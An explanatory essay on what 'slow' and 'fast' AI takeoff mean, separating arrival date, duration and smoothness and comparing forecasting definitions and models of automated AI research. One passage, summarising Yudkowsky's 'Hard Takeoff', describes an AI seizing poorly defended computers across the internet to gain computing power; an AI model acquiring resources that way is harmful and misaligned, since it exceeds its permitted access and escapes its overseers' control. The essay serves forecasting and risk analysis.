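# Gradual AI progress and fast AI progress: two meanings of "slow takeoff"

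## Three separate questions about AI takeoff: when, how smoothly and how long

"Takeoff" is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability, or from a small effect on the world, to vastly greater ability or effect. Researchers disagree about how it will go, and for years they have sorted their views into "slow takeoff" and "fast takeoff".

The labels mislead people. Suppose a researcher tells a government adviser that takeoff will be slow. Often the researcher means only that AI will improve without jumps, with each system somewhat better than the one before. The adviser concludes that the government has decades to prepare, even though the researcher may expect takeoff to be over in two years.

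Insiders make the same mistake. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, posted on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of the debate, Raemon (2024) admitted to having long thought "slow takeoff" meant one that takes more calendar time, when the people using the phrase meant a smooth one. Raemon also equates a longer takeoff with "long timelines", but "timelines" normally refers to how far away advanced AI is, not how long takeoff lasts once it has begun.

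Two milestones help to separate these questions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as human professionals. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all of that work. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence, says takeoff speed classically means the time from AGI to superintelligence, though she finds both terms slippery. Other authors use different start and end points.

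The first question is when AGI will arrive. The second is how long the takeoff will last, meaning how much time will pass between AGI and superintelligence. The third is how smooth progress will be between the two. Progress is smooth if no step is far larger than the recent trend would suggest, and abrupt otherwise.

An arrival date means little without a named milestone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A duration likewise means little without two named milestones, one for the start and one for the end.

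Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), treats the questions separately. It assumes that the date of advanced AI is uncertain, that AI could speed up its own development, and that capability will rise without large jumps. It adds that progress without large jumps could be fast or slow in calendar time.

### The same climb in a hundredth of the time

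AI progress can be smooth and still be fast. Let f(t) be the capability of the best AI system t years after AGI, and suppose that f has no jumps. In a second world where capability is f(100t), AI passes through the same levels in the same order, but a hundred times faster.

The second curve, f(100t), is a hundred times steeper at every level, but it has no jumps either. f is continuous, which means that its change stays below any chosen amount over a short enough stretch of time. For f(100t), the same is true over a stretch a hundred times shorter.

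AI systems come out one at a time, so progress always has steps, and it is smooth if no step is out of line with the ones before it. Compressing the timeline also preserves this smoothness. Suppose that in the original world a new generation of AI appears every year, each about 15% more capable than the last. After fifty years and fifty generations, capability has risen a thousandfold. In the compressed world, the same fifty generations appear three or four days apart, and the thousandfold rise takes six months. The test scores, listed in order without dates, would look the same in both worlds. The difference would matter to a parliament that needs two years to pass a law. In the original world, two generations would appear before the law passed, while in the compressed world the law would take effect eighteen months after the fiftieth generation appeared.

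If the same AI progress is compressed into less time, takeoff is shorter but just as smooth. The arrival date is independent of both smoothness and duration. If AGI comes twenty years later and everything after it follows as before, takeoff happens later but is just as smooth and lasts just as long.

Speeding up progress by a factor smaller than a hundred would be enough to cause trouble. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that rapid AI progress would force the world to settle large questions far faster than suits human institutions. Moorhouse and MacAskill, who wrote it, think AI will more likely than not bring at least a century of technological progress within a decade, which is a speedup of at least ten times.

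Progress can also speed up gradually. Suppose the first new generation after AGI takes a year, as before, and each later one takes a tenth less time than the one before it. The fifty generations now fit into just under ten years. The first half take nine years and three months, and the rest arrive in the remaining eight months, with the last taking about two days. Neither the size of the steps nor the time between them ever changes suddenly, but someone who extrapolated the first nine years in a straight line would badly underestimate progress in the tenth.

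A harder case is one where the pace of AI progress multiplies within weeks, which would look like a jump on a chart against calendar time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* therefore judges smoothness against the inputs to AI progress, namely computing power, research effort and data. DeepMind's researchers think there is a significant chance of a large jump with respect to time if AI reaches expert level at machine-learning research. They would still call the progress continuous, because research effort would have risen sharply too. This convention is reasonable, but readers could wrongly take "continuous" to mean that progress will be gradual in calendar time.

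AI progress can be gradual and still fast. The blogger Scott Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous, with every point barely higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but still dangerously steep to ski down. He was correcting his earlier essay, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), which had explained "slow takeoff" as a gradual exponential curve and said that it would leave time to prepare. He changed his language because of a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human cognitive work to nearly all of it in about three years, with no jump on the way.

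### Four kinds of takeoff

Shape and duration can vary separately, so there are four combinations. The scenarios below all assume that AGI arrives in 2030, a date chosen only to set aside the question of when it will arrive.

A takeoff could be both smooth and long. AGI would be only slightly better than the systems before it, and better ones would follow every year. But each improvement would have to wait for new chip factories and for experiments that run for months, so that superintelligence came in, say, 2070. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that the economist Robin Hanson expected roughly this kind of AI revolution. He thought it would resemble the Industrial Revolution, in which people built one technology on another over decades and no single moment marked the change. The people whom Sarma and colleagues call economic sceptics expect something similar for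 AI's effects, whatever happens to its abilities. They think that even if AGI comes early, robotics, regulation and the reorganisation of firms will delay the transformation of the economy until the 2040s or later.

If AI systems do the research instead, the same small improvements follow one another faster, and superintelligence arrives in the middle of 2031. This takeoff is smooth and short. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a similar picture in mind. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports the group's estimate that 1.5 years would separate an AI that fully automates software engineering from one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The estimate assumes "full speed", meaning that a laboratory divides its computing power as usual and no regulation interferes. Cotra, on Planned Obsolescence, describes capability in the group's model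 as growing rapidly but smoothly.

An abrupt and short takeoff is the oldest kind in this debate. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, expected a discontinuity when an AI understands how to do AI theory in the way human researchers do, since it could then redesign itself. He also considered a sudden gain in resources, such as an AI running on a thousand processors taking over every poorly defended computer on the internet. The AI would be no cleverer at first, but it would have vastly more computing power. Suppose, for example, that in March 2030 a laboratory's AGI does competent professional work and is improving at the usual pace. Then one change to its design gives it a far deeper grasp of how systems like itself work. The next version, a week later, is years ahead of the trend and designs its own successor, and by April there is superintelligence.

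An abrupt takeoff can also be long. Suppose AGI arrives in 2030 and barely improves for three years. Then a new training method produces a system that goes, in a single release, from the level of a good professional to far beyond the best human engineers. After that, progress stalls because the method does little for other kinds of work and each further gain needs slow physical experiments. Superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2053. This takeoff includes an enormous jump but lasts 23 years. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, allows for this case by saying that a slow takeoff could include surprising breakthroughs. Yudkowsky's essay describes a similar plateau, in which an AI is still improving itself, but so slowly that it will need another fifty years to make the changes it already has in mind. The AI escapes the plateau by grabbing more computers.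 If it couldn't get them, those changes would take the full fifty years.

All four are possible, but they need not be equally likely. Yudkowsky argued that once an AI's improvements feed back into its ability to improve itself, the process should either peter out quickly or run away. He thought progress would be gradual and at a human pace only if diminishing returns had exactly the right strength. His essay illustrates the feedback with a bond whose owner spends the returns on more bonds. The holding y grows according to dy/dt = m·y, where m is a constant, and the solution is the exponential curve y = e^(mt). A commenter applied the equation to AI itself and objected that m can take any value and no particular value separates slow from fast, so the equation is informative only once somebody has estimated m. The objection is correct about the equation. Multiplying m by 100 replaces f(t) with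 f(100t), which speeds up the exponential but leaves it just as smooth. But Yudkowsky used the bond only as an analogy. He thought it would be odd if Moore's law, the exponential improvement of computer chips, stayed exponential once the improving computers did the research. His case for a short takeoff rests on that expectation and on his arguments about windfalls, insights and the returns to intelligence.

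*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models AI progress as a series of separate ideas, each of which improves AI by some fraction. The pace of progress and the size of the ideas can be set separately. If the initial doubling time is 4.5 months and progress consists of very many small ideas, growth becomes infinite after 16.65 months. If progress consists of a few large ideas instead, the date is much less certain, and the chance that growth becomes infinite within a year is between 14% and 20%. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, but the first case is an example of a smooth takeoff that lasts less than a year and a half. The results also suggest that the size of the ideas mainly affects how well anyone could predict when the takeoff ends.

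Arrival dates can go with any of the four combinations, though they too may be correlated with the rest in practice. Cotra thinks that people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect it to start later. But she suspects that many who are not much worried about AI now expect AGI very early but a very slow takeoff, or none at all, because they think automating science would speed up research only modestly. A decade ago, debates often centred on whether AGI was twenty years away or more than a hundred. Two people can now agree that it is five years away and still disagree about nearly everything that follows. Cotra also points out that the insiders' "slow" takeoff should give little comfort, because the world would still go from automated science to something unrecognisable within years.

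### How "slow" came to mean two things

The vocabulary goes back to a debate in late 2008 between Hanson and Yudkowsky, whose online posts *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects. They debated whether generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, or "foom". Hanson expected gradual change over decades or centuries, while Yudkowsky expected sudden change over a period of between a few hours and a few years. Because they disagreed about both shape and duration, a single pair of words could cover both disagreements. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* classified takeoffs by duration alone, and a "slow" one took decades or centuries, according to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6*. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano took up the gradualist side and called a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over some complete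 four-year period before it first doubles within one year. His definition concerns how growth builds up, and it allows growth to become explosive afterwards. AISafety.info, an introductory website about the field, cites Christiano's "slow takeoff" as an example of a continuous process that eventually becomes very fast. A six-year transition could thus be "slow" by Christiano's definition but "moderate" by Bostrom's.

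## What each definition of takeoff measures

Bostrom classified takeoffs only by how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to strong superintelligence, which he defined as far greater than the combined intellect of humanity. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* notes that this duration is measured in real-world time. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A smooth path and an abrupt one are classified the same way if they take the same amount of time.

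The answer depends on when the clock starts. In *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, Baumann doubts that "human-level" will ever be a sensible description of AI. Computers already play chess and Go far better than any human but tend to lack common sense, and he expects AI's strengths to remain uneven. By the time AI matches humans at its weakest skill, it will be far better than them at most others. On this view, human-level AI comes at the end of takeoff, so starting the clock there misses most of it.

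A loose definition of AGI has the opposite effect. Cotra observes on Planned Obsolescence that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a mild version in mind, which makes their takeoffs look longer. Suppose AI can do most office work in 2030, matches professionals at nearly everything in 2033 and becomes superintelligent in 2034. Two forecasters who both expect this could report takeoffs of four years and one year, depending on whether they count the 2030 or the 2033 AI as AGI.

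### Time measured by how much happens

Baumann would rather measure the share of the world's economic activity that comes from autonomous AI systems. Takeoff might then run from when they contribute 10% to when they contribute 90%. If AI could do the work but nobody deployed it, he would count the share it could take over. Davidson also measures ability rather than use, with takeoff running from AI that can do 20% of cognitive work to AI that can do all of it.

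Baumann also questions whether takeoff should be measured in calendar years. If the whole world is moving twenty times faster when takeoff happens, for instance because people have learned to run copies of human brains on computers, far more will happen in a calendar year than happens now. He therefore distinguishes physical time from economic and political time. The world economy currently doubles about every 20 years, so one economic year is the time it takes to grow by about 3.5%. A takeoff in which output quadruples lasts 40 economic years, even if it takes only five calendar years.

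Political time works the same way, except that the unit is the amount that social values and the relative power of people and institutions now change in an average year. Ten political years bring ten times as much change. Baumann admits in a footnote that this unit is hard to define precisely. If power shifts back and forth at random, the total shift grows only with the square root of time, so ten times the change of one ordinary year would take a hundred ordinary years rather than ten. Economic time makes no sense when growth is zero or negative, even though an economic collapse can cause a great deal of political change.

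Baumann finds it plausible that takeoff will be quite fast in physical time but much slower in economic or political time. The latter two measures are useful for describing how much the world will change during takeoff. But an official who learns that takeoff will last 40 economic years still doesn't know whether there is time to pass a law.

Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by the pace of physical technology. She imagines that AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human rate, those fields will then make in each calendar year. On what Planned Obsolescence describes as the classic "fast" view, physical technology hardly speeds up during the months in which AI improves itself, and then centuries' worth of progress arrives within months, weeks or even days.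 On the "slow" view, AI can't improve itself so quickly until machines have also taken over the physical work behind it, so technology speeds up more gradually and people outside the laboratories see it coming. A figure of ten years of progress per year doesn't show whether the progress comes in jumps or how long it will last.

### Jumps measured in years of past progress

Katja Grace and others at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, wanted to measure how abrupt progress is. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what people would have expected from past progress. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the old trend would have needed to produce the same improvement.

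AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures the size of a discontinuity in years of progress at the previous rate. In its example, a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year, and an invention now raises it to 800. The 200-unit increase would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group ignores discontinuities of less than ten years and calls those of at least 100 years large.

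The size of a discontinuity is given in years of progress at the current rate, not in the time the jump takes, so a 95-year discontinuity can happen in an afternoon. The measure is meant to describe the shape of progress, but this unit makes it depend on pace too. In the earlier example, a new generation of AI appears every year in the original world and every three or four days in the compressed one. Suppose that in each world one release brings as much improvement as twenty ordinary generations. The leap in ability is identical, but it is a discontinuity of 19 years in the original world and about ten weeks in the compressed one, far below the group's threshold. Once progress is fast, almost nothing can count as a discontinuity of ten years at the current rate. Comparing the leap with the usual size of a step would avoid this problem.

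A sudden jump after a period of no progress may not count as a discontinuity either, because AI Impacts compares each new point with the level that the trend predicted for that date. If nothing happens for a hundred years and then all the expected progress arrives at once, the discontinuity is zero, even though people who lived through the change would surely call it abrupt.

The choice of what to measure can matter even more. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), but it is unclear whether they were any progress at all in energy released per dollar. The first of any new kind of thing is also an infinite discontinuity in the number of such things, because the past trend was flat at zero. AI Impacts excludes these cases, since otherwise the first AGI would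 be an infinite jump by definition. One ability can also jump while overall progress is steady. By the time self-driving cars are safe enough to replace human drivers, they might be much better than humans at noticing bicycles, so their arrival could cause a jump in bicycle safety. But AI Impacts points out that new technology can usually assist people before it replaces them, which would make the improvement more gradual.

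Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI forecasting, built his definition of "continuous takeoff" on Grace's work. In a continuous takeoff, AI develops roughly as one would expect from past progress, and no single project suddenly produces a system far more competent than everyone else's. A takeoff either meets this definition or doesn't. One of Barnett's examples is a type of image generator that made crude black-and-white faces in 2014 and nearly photorealistic ones by late 2018. He counts this as continuous because each paper improved only slightly on the last, however quickly the papers came. He thinks the calendar time between AGI and superintelligence matters less than whether one project breaks away from the trend.

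### Doublings of world output

Christiano set out his doubling rule in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*. He used world output because he thought it was a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones. He expected AI that makes output grow by perhaps 50% in a year to arrive before AI powerful enough to make it grow by 100%. He thought the gap would probably be years, not months or decades.

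Suppose successive doublings of world output take four years, two years, one year, half a year and so on. The four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling begins, so this takeoff is "slow". Yet the first three doublings take only seven years in total, and all later doublings fit into one more year, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to 1.

Output in year t is 8/(8 − t), which is a hyperbola. Growth is 14% in the first year, 25% in the fourth, 50% in the sixth and 100% in the seventh. The formula makes output infinite in year 8, which is impossible in a real economy, but output rises without a jump until then. A government that waited for the four-year doubling to finish before it took takeoff seriously would have two years until the one-year doubling began.

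A path can also be "slow" by this rule even if it contains an enormous jump. If output doubles over four years, keeps growing at the same rate for two more, and then rises a hundredfold in a day, the takeoff is still "slow" because the four-year doubling came before the jump.

Conversely, a path with no jumps can be "fast". If each doubling takes a tenth as long as the one before, say ten years, then one year, then five weeks, output can follow a smooth curve, but no four-year doubling is complete before the first one-year doubling begins. For smooth curves on which each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the last, the dividing line between slow and fast is a quarter. The rule is therefore mainly a test of how sharply growth accelerates, though it also depends on the fixed periods of four years and one year. If output never doubles within a year, the rule classifies the path as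 neither slow nor fast.

Christiano added that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling, and so on. The rule can therefore be tested against history. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for times when output doubled in n years without having first doubled in 4n years or less, and found only two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as four thousand. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, with no record of an earlier doubling that took 24,000 years or less.

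The evidence for the older case is thin. AI Impacts reasoned that output had grown by $0.6 billion in the 15,000 years just before it, a third of the $1.8 billion needed for a doubling. At that rate a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. The Industrial Revolution isn't among the exceptions, so it was "slow" in Christiano's sense. A "fast" takeoff would be unlike nearly all of economic history, but even a "slow" one would require world output to double in four years, when it now takes about twenty. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff a probability of about a third.

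Hanson also expected gradual change, but his dispute with Yudkowsky was largely about whether a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. He thought none would, because many projects would improve side by side as AI spread through the economy, somewhat as electricity did. He has also argued that machine intelligence could make world output double within months, so his "slow" takeoff could involve very fast growth.

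Hanson's criterion compares the abilities of the leading project with those of everyone else. It doesn't measure whether progress is gradual or how long it takes. One laboratory could gradually pull ahead of everyone else over thirty years. If a hundred laboratories adopted the same published discovery, they could all jump forward in the same week without any of them gaining a lead.

### One takeoff under every definition

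In a hypothetical version of the path on which doublings last four years, two years, one year and so on, autonomous AI systems contribute 10% of world output in year 3, 50% in year 5 and 90% in year 7. AGI arrives in year 5 and superintelligence in year 7. Laboratories release slightly better systems every month, and no release is more than three months ahead of the trend. Dozens of companies in several countries keep up with one another. In the first year after AGI, physical technology advances as much as it would have in ten years at the old rate.

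| Definition | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's clock time | Duration | Two years: "moderate" |
| AI's share of output, from 10% to 90% | Duration | Four calendar years, or about 46 economic years |
| Cotra's yardstick | Pace | Ten years of progress per year |
| Grace's discontinuity | Shape, affected by pace | At most three months: no discontinuity |
| Barnett's continuous takeoff | Shape | Continuous |
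| Christiano's doubling rule | Acceleration of growth, in fixed calendar periods | "Slow" |
| Hanson's criterion | How widely growth is spread | Widely spread |

The 46 economic years come from a fivefold rise in output between year 3 and year 7. Baumann also suggests checking for acceleration by comparing the time from 10% to 50% with the time from 50% to 90%. Both stretches take two calendar years here, but the second is more than twice as long in economic time because the economy is growing much faster by then. The example gives no figure for political time, since output figures don't measure how far power and values have shifted.

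If superintelligence arrived five days after AGI, through a hundred small releases about an hour apart, the takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's definition. It would still be slow by Christiano's definition if world output had completed a four-year doubling a year before AGI.

If the AI milestones stay where they were but hardly anyone uses AI until year 6, with output growing at 3.5% a year until then and exploding afterward, the takeoff becomes "fast" by Christiano's rule, while Bostrom's measure still gives two years. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a similar case, in which AI improves gradually but has little effect on total output until it is about to transform the economy. If instead a single company made all the releases and left everyone else far behind, the result would change under Hanson's criterion but not under Bostrom's or Christiano's.

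### Which trend, and how many data points?

People who agree on every past figure can still disagree about whether later growth fits the past trend. Suppose the example also covers earlier years, with one doubling that took sixteen years and then one that took eight, ending in year 0. In year 0 an economist fits an exponential curve to the previous 21 years, finds that output doubled about every 11 years, and predicts that it will be 54% higher in year 7. Output in year 7 is actually eight times its year 0 level, which a colleague who fitted a hyperbola to the same figures would have predicted exactly. The economist will say that growth broke with the past, even though there was no jump, while the colleague will say that it continued as before.

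The same ambiguity affects real records. AI Impacts assumes that a trend is linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else. On that assumption, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest class of warship had eleven discontinuities of between ten and a hundred years from 1637 to 1876, and the weight of water those ships displaced had six. But AI Impacts also found that a hyperbola fits both records well enough to leave no discontinuity of more than ten years. The *Great Eastern*, a giant civilian steamship, is about 400 years ahead of the trend on the first assumption and 11 or 13 years ahead if the trend is hyperbolic.

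World output raises the same problem. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* notes that world output over the last 10,000 years fits a hyperbolic pattern. Someone who takes that pattern as the trend might see explosive growth from AI as a return to it, while someone who extrapolates the steady growth of recent decades would see a sharp break.

A large change of pace may also not register as a discontinuity. When jet-propelled cars appeared, the annual rise in the land speed record went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour. But AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years when it measured progress against a single straight line through all the records. When it split the history into several straight lines, it found four discontinuities of 12 to 25 years.

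AI Impacts usually starts a new trend once two points in a row suggest faster growth, so a lasting speedup soon becomes part of the expected trend. A research feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research, poses the same difficulty. AI Impacts says such a loop "would not strictly be a discontinuity", because each step would be only a little faster than the last, but that it could look much like one if growth became fast enough quickly enough.

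How smooth a curve looks also depends on how often it is measured. Suppose the economist has figures only for every seventh year. In year 7, output is eight times what it was at the last measurement. That growth would have taken about 34 years at the earlier exponential rate instead of seven, so there is a discontinuity of 27 years. If the economist applies the same method to yearly figures for the same economy, no year up to then is more than about six years ahead of the trend.

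Infrequent measurement can also hide a jump. In the takeoff where AI makes a huge leap in 2033 and then stalls until superintelligence in 2053, someone who looked only at 2030 and 2053 would see a moderate rise over 23 years. Very frequent measurement can make regular progress look like a series of jumps. If a new generation of AI appears once a year, a daily record of the best system will show a flat line for months and then a year's progress overnight.

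AI Impacts had figures for European book production at intervals of 50 or 100 years, and found five discontinuities of more than ten years between 600 and 1800, four of them of more than 100 years. With data this sparse, ordinary fluctuations can put a single point a century ahead of the trend. The change in growth rate is easier to see. Shortly after the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43.

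## How automated AI research shortens a smooth path

To improve their systems, researchers at AI companies think of changes to the algorithms, write code to try them, run experiments, study the results and train a new model that uses whatever worked. When AI takes over part of this work, the next model arrives sooner. If that model is better at research, it takes over more of the work, and the model after it arrives sooner still. This research feedback loop can run on small improvements alone.

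Automation speeds up AI research only slightly at first. Scott Alexander, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines a coding assistant that does 1% of the work of building the next AI. If people still do the rest, they finish about 1% sooner. If AI does half of the work almost instantly, they finish twice as fast, and if it does 95%, twenty times as fast. AGI could by definition do all of it, and the pace would then not depend on how fast people work.

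It also takes far more computing power to train an AI than to run it, so a company that has just trained an AGI can run an enormous number of copies. Alexander quotes an example from Davidson. Suppose 20,000 good researchers now double the efficiency of AI software every two years, so that a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time of AGI, the easy discoveries have been made, and a doubling takes a hundred times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. Suppose also that training the AGI took 10^32 operations over four months, and that running one copy takes 10^16 operations a second. A tenth of the training chips can then run about 100 million copies. If each copy does as much in a day as a human researcher, they can do 4 million researcher-years of work in about two weeks. Davidson considers these assumptions conservative, and estimates that the first doubling would take about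 a month.

In this example, research has become a hundred times harder, but there are five thousand times as many researchers. Whether later doublings come faster or slower depends on which of the two grows more quickly from then on.

### The loop as a formula

Suppose a company's hardware is fixed and AI does all of its research. Let S be the company's software efficiency, or how much AI work it gets out of each chip. When S doubles, the same chips do twice as much research per month.

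Meanwhile, the research gets harder. The returns parameter r is the number of times S doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. To double S, the company must multiply its cumulative effort by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. The workforce is also twice as large, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

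The same argument can be made with calculus. Cumulative effort R grows at a rate proportional to S, and S is proportional to R^r. Differentiating S gives dS/dt ∝ R^(r−1) · dR/dt. Since R is proportional to S^(1/r), the first factor is proportional to S^(1−1/r). The second is proportional to S, so dS/dt ∝ S^(2−1/r).

If r is 1, the growing workforce and the growing difficulty cancel out, and S doubles at regular intervals. The doublings speed up if r is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1. In each of the table's three cases, the first doubling takes three months and S doubles ten times, which makes the software about a thousand times as efficient.

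| r | Each doubling compared with the last | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 3 months | 9.8 months | 43 months | about 160 months |
| 1 | The same | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 30 months |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 3 months | 1.4 months | 0.5 months | about 14 months |

The same climb takes more than thirteen years in the slowest case and just over one year in the fastest, and none of the three curves has a jump. If t is the time in months and S starts at 1, the curves are approximately (1 + t/8.7)^(7/3), 2^(t/3) and (1 − t/16.7)^(−7/2). With r = 1.4, a company that updated its AI every day would make the AI about 0.7% more efficient on the first day and about 5% more efficient on the last. Each day's gain would be close to the previous day's, but by the end efficiency would double in half a month.

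If r stayed at 1.4, S would become infinite after 16.7 months, so r must fall or progress must hit some other limit before then. If r fell gradually, progress would slow down as smoothly as it had sped up.

Nobody knows r well. In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research has produced about 1.25 doublings of efficiency, but calls the spending figures shaky. With r = 1.25, the ten doublings would take about 17 months. But companies' computing power also grew over the period the estimate covers. If some of the gains came from larger experiments rather than more research, the true r for fixed hardware is lower, and it wouldn't have to be much lower for the doublings to slow down.

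The research group Forethought estimates the figure in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden. A software intelligence explosion is AI progress that keeps speeding up without extra hardware. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson and Houlden rely mainly on how much less computing power AI has needed over time to reach the same performance, then raise their estimate because better software also lets AI do new things with the same computing power. The AI Futures Project prefers to estimate how quickly AI gets better at choosing research directions and experiments, because it expects most of the acceleration to come from that improvement.

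*Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) argues that even if the software loop never takes off or soon levels out, AI could also speed up progress by designing better chips and eventually producing them. These wider loops might start more gradually but could still become very fast. The paper argues that each loop could raise effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by software efficiency, by 20 to 30 factors of ten before reaching physical limits. Past returns to hardware research have been much higher than those to software research. Davidson's earlier report estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research led to roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. However, better chip designs add computing power only once factories can make the chips.

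### Three years from a fifth of the work to all of it

The formula applies once AI does all the research, while Davidson's model also covers the years when people and AI share the work. The model divides a distance by a speed. The distance is the increase in effective compute needed to go from training AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to training AI that can do all of them.

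Davidson's best guess for that distance is a factor of 10,000, but anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million seems plausible to him. The evidence is thin. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which would make the factor about 100,000. The link between brain size and IQ in humans suggests a factor of only about 100, but that comparison ignores how uneven AI's abilities are, so the distance could be much larger.

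The speed of takeoff depends on how fast algorithms improve, computing gets cheaper and spending rises, and these growth rates add up. In Davidson's simplest calculation, where AI does none of the research, effective compute roughly triples every year and takeoff lasts eight years. In a fuller simulation of human investment, with more bottlenecks, takeoff lasts twelve years, or about five when AI helps with the research.

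Davidson then ran the simulation 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The median takeoff lasted about three years, partly because many runs had a shorter distance to cover and partly because AI research was often easier to automate than other work. Takeoff lasted less than ten months in a tenth of the runs and more than twelve and a half years in another tenth.

The acceleration is gradual at first and then very steep. Ten years before AI can do all cognitive work, the median doubling time for software efficiency is 2.9 years. It falls to 2.4 years with five years to go, 1.2 years with two to go and about ten weeks with one to go. Davidson then expects the step from AGI to superintelligence to take 1 to 12 months, mainly because software efficiency already doubles about once a year and AGI would multiply the effort going into software research at least tenfold.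 Progress might be much harder by then, or might have to wait for expensive experiments and months-long training runs, but Davidson thinks a year would probably still be enough.

The model can't show whether takeoff will be smooth, because it assumes that ability rises continuously with effective compute. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, describe the model's forecast as "pretty fast" even though it has "no discontinuities".

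Davidson published the forecast in January 2023 with a median date of 2043 for AI that can do all cognitive work. Computing power and algorithms have since advanced faster than he expected, and with newer data the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project. The estimated length of takeoff depends on how much computation AGI needs. When Davidson cut the median requirement by a factor of 100,000, the median takeoff shrank from 2.9 years to 1.7.

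### When AI writes the code and chooses the experiments

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop over the next few years. Its takeoff model resembled the formula above. Once AI had fully automated AI research, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling took three months, ten doublings would take just under ten months.

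In the group's next model, from December 2025, such a rapid takeoff is less likely. The model separates coding from "research taste", which is the ability to set good research directions, choose experiments and learn from their results. AI that writes all the code lets a company set up experiments faster, but the company has limited computing power to run them, so beyond some point better coding helps very little. Better taste continues to help, because the company learns more from each experiment. Without more computing power, progress then speeds up only if AI's taste improves faster than good ideas become hard to find.

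On the group's median estimates, if taste were the only thing that improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. If the first doubling again took three months, ten doublings would take about six and a half years. But the group is very unsure of its estimates. The doublings get faster in 38% of its simulations, and in 17% they do so at least as sharply as in AI 2027. The full model also includes growth in computing power and improvements in coding, so its takeoffs are shorter than they would be with taste alone.

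The simulations give a 26% chance that superintelligence will arrive less than a year after AI that can replace all of a company's coders, and a 43% chance that it will arrive within three years. Eli Lifland, a co-author, raised these figures by hand to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy.

Earlier versions of the forecasting model let software improvements take effect at once, although a company has to train an AI model before it can benefit from a new training algorithm. The newest version, described in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) by the same group, simulates the training of the leading AI model, which gives somewhat slower takeoffs and fewer very fast ones. One of its authors suspects that the forecasting model still omits other delays, and therefore gives each simulated takeoff a 25% chance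 of having a minimum length of six months, measured from full automation of coding to AI at least as good as top experts at nearly everything.

The group also compared AI 2027 with events since its publication and found that they have moved at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. These events precede the takeoff, so they are better evidence of when it will start than of how long it will last.

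Much simpler models can also produce rapid growth. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes one in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. In the median case, AI does more than 99% of AI research by late 2032. In most of the simulations, AI becomes between a thousand and ten million times more efficient by 2035, or about 10 to 23 doublings. The analysis concludes that existing trends would probably still lead to extremely powerful AI even if AI never fully automated coding or acquired superhuman research taste.

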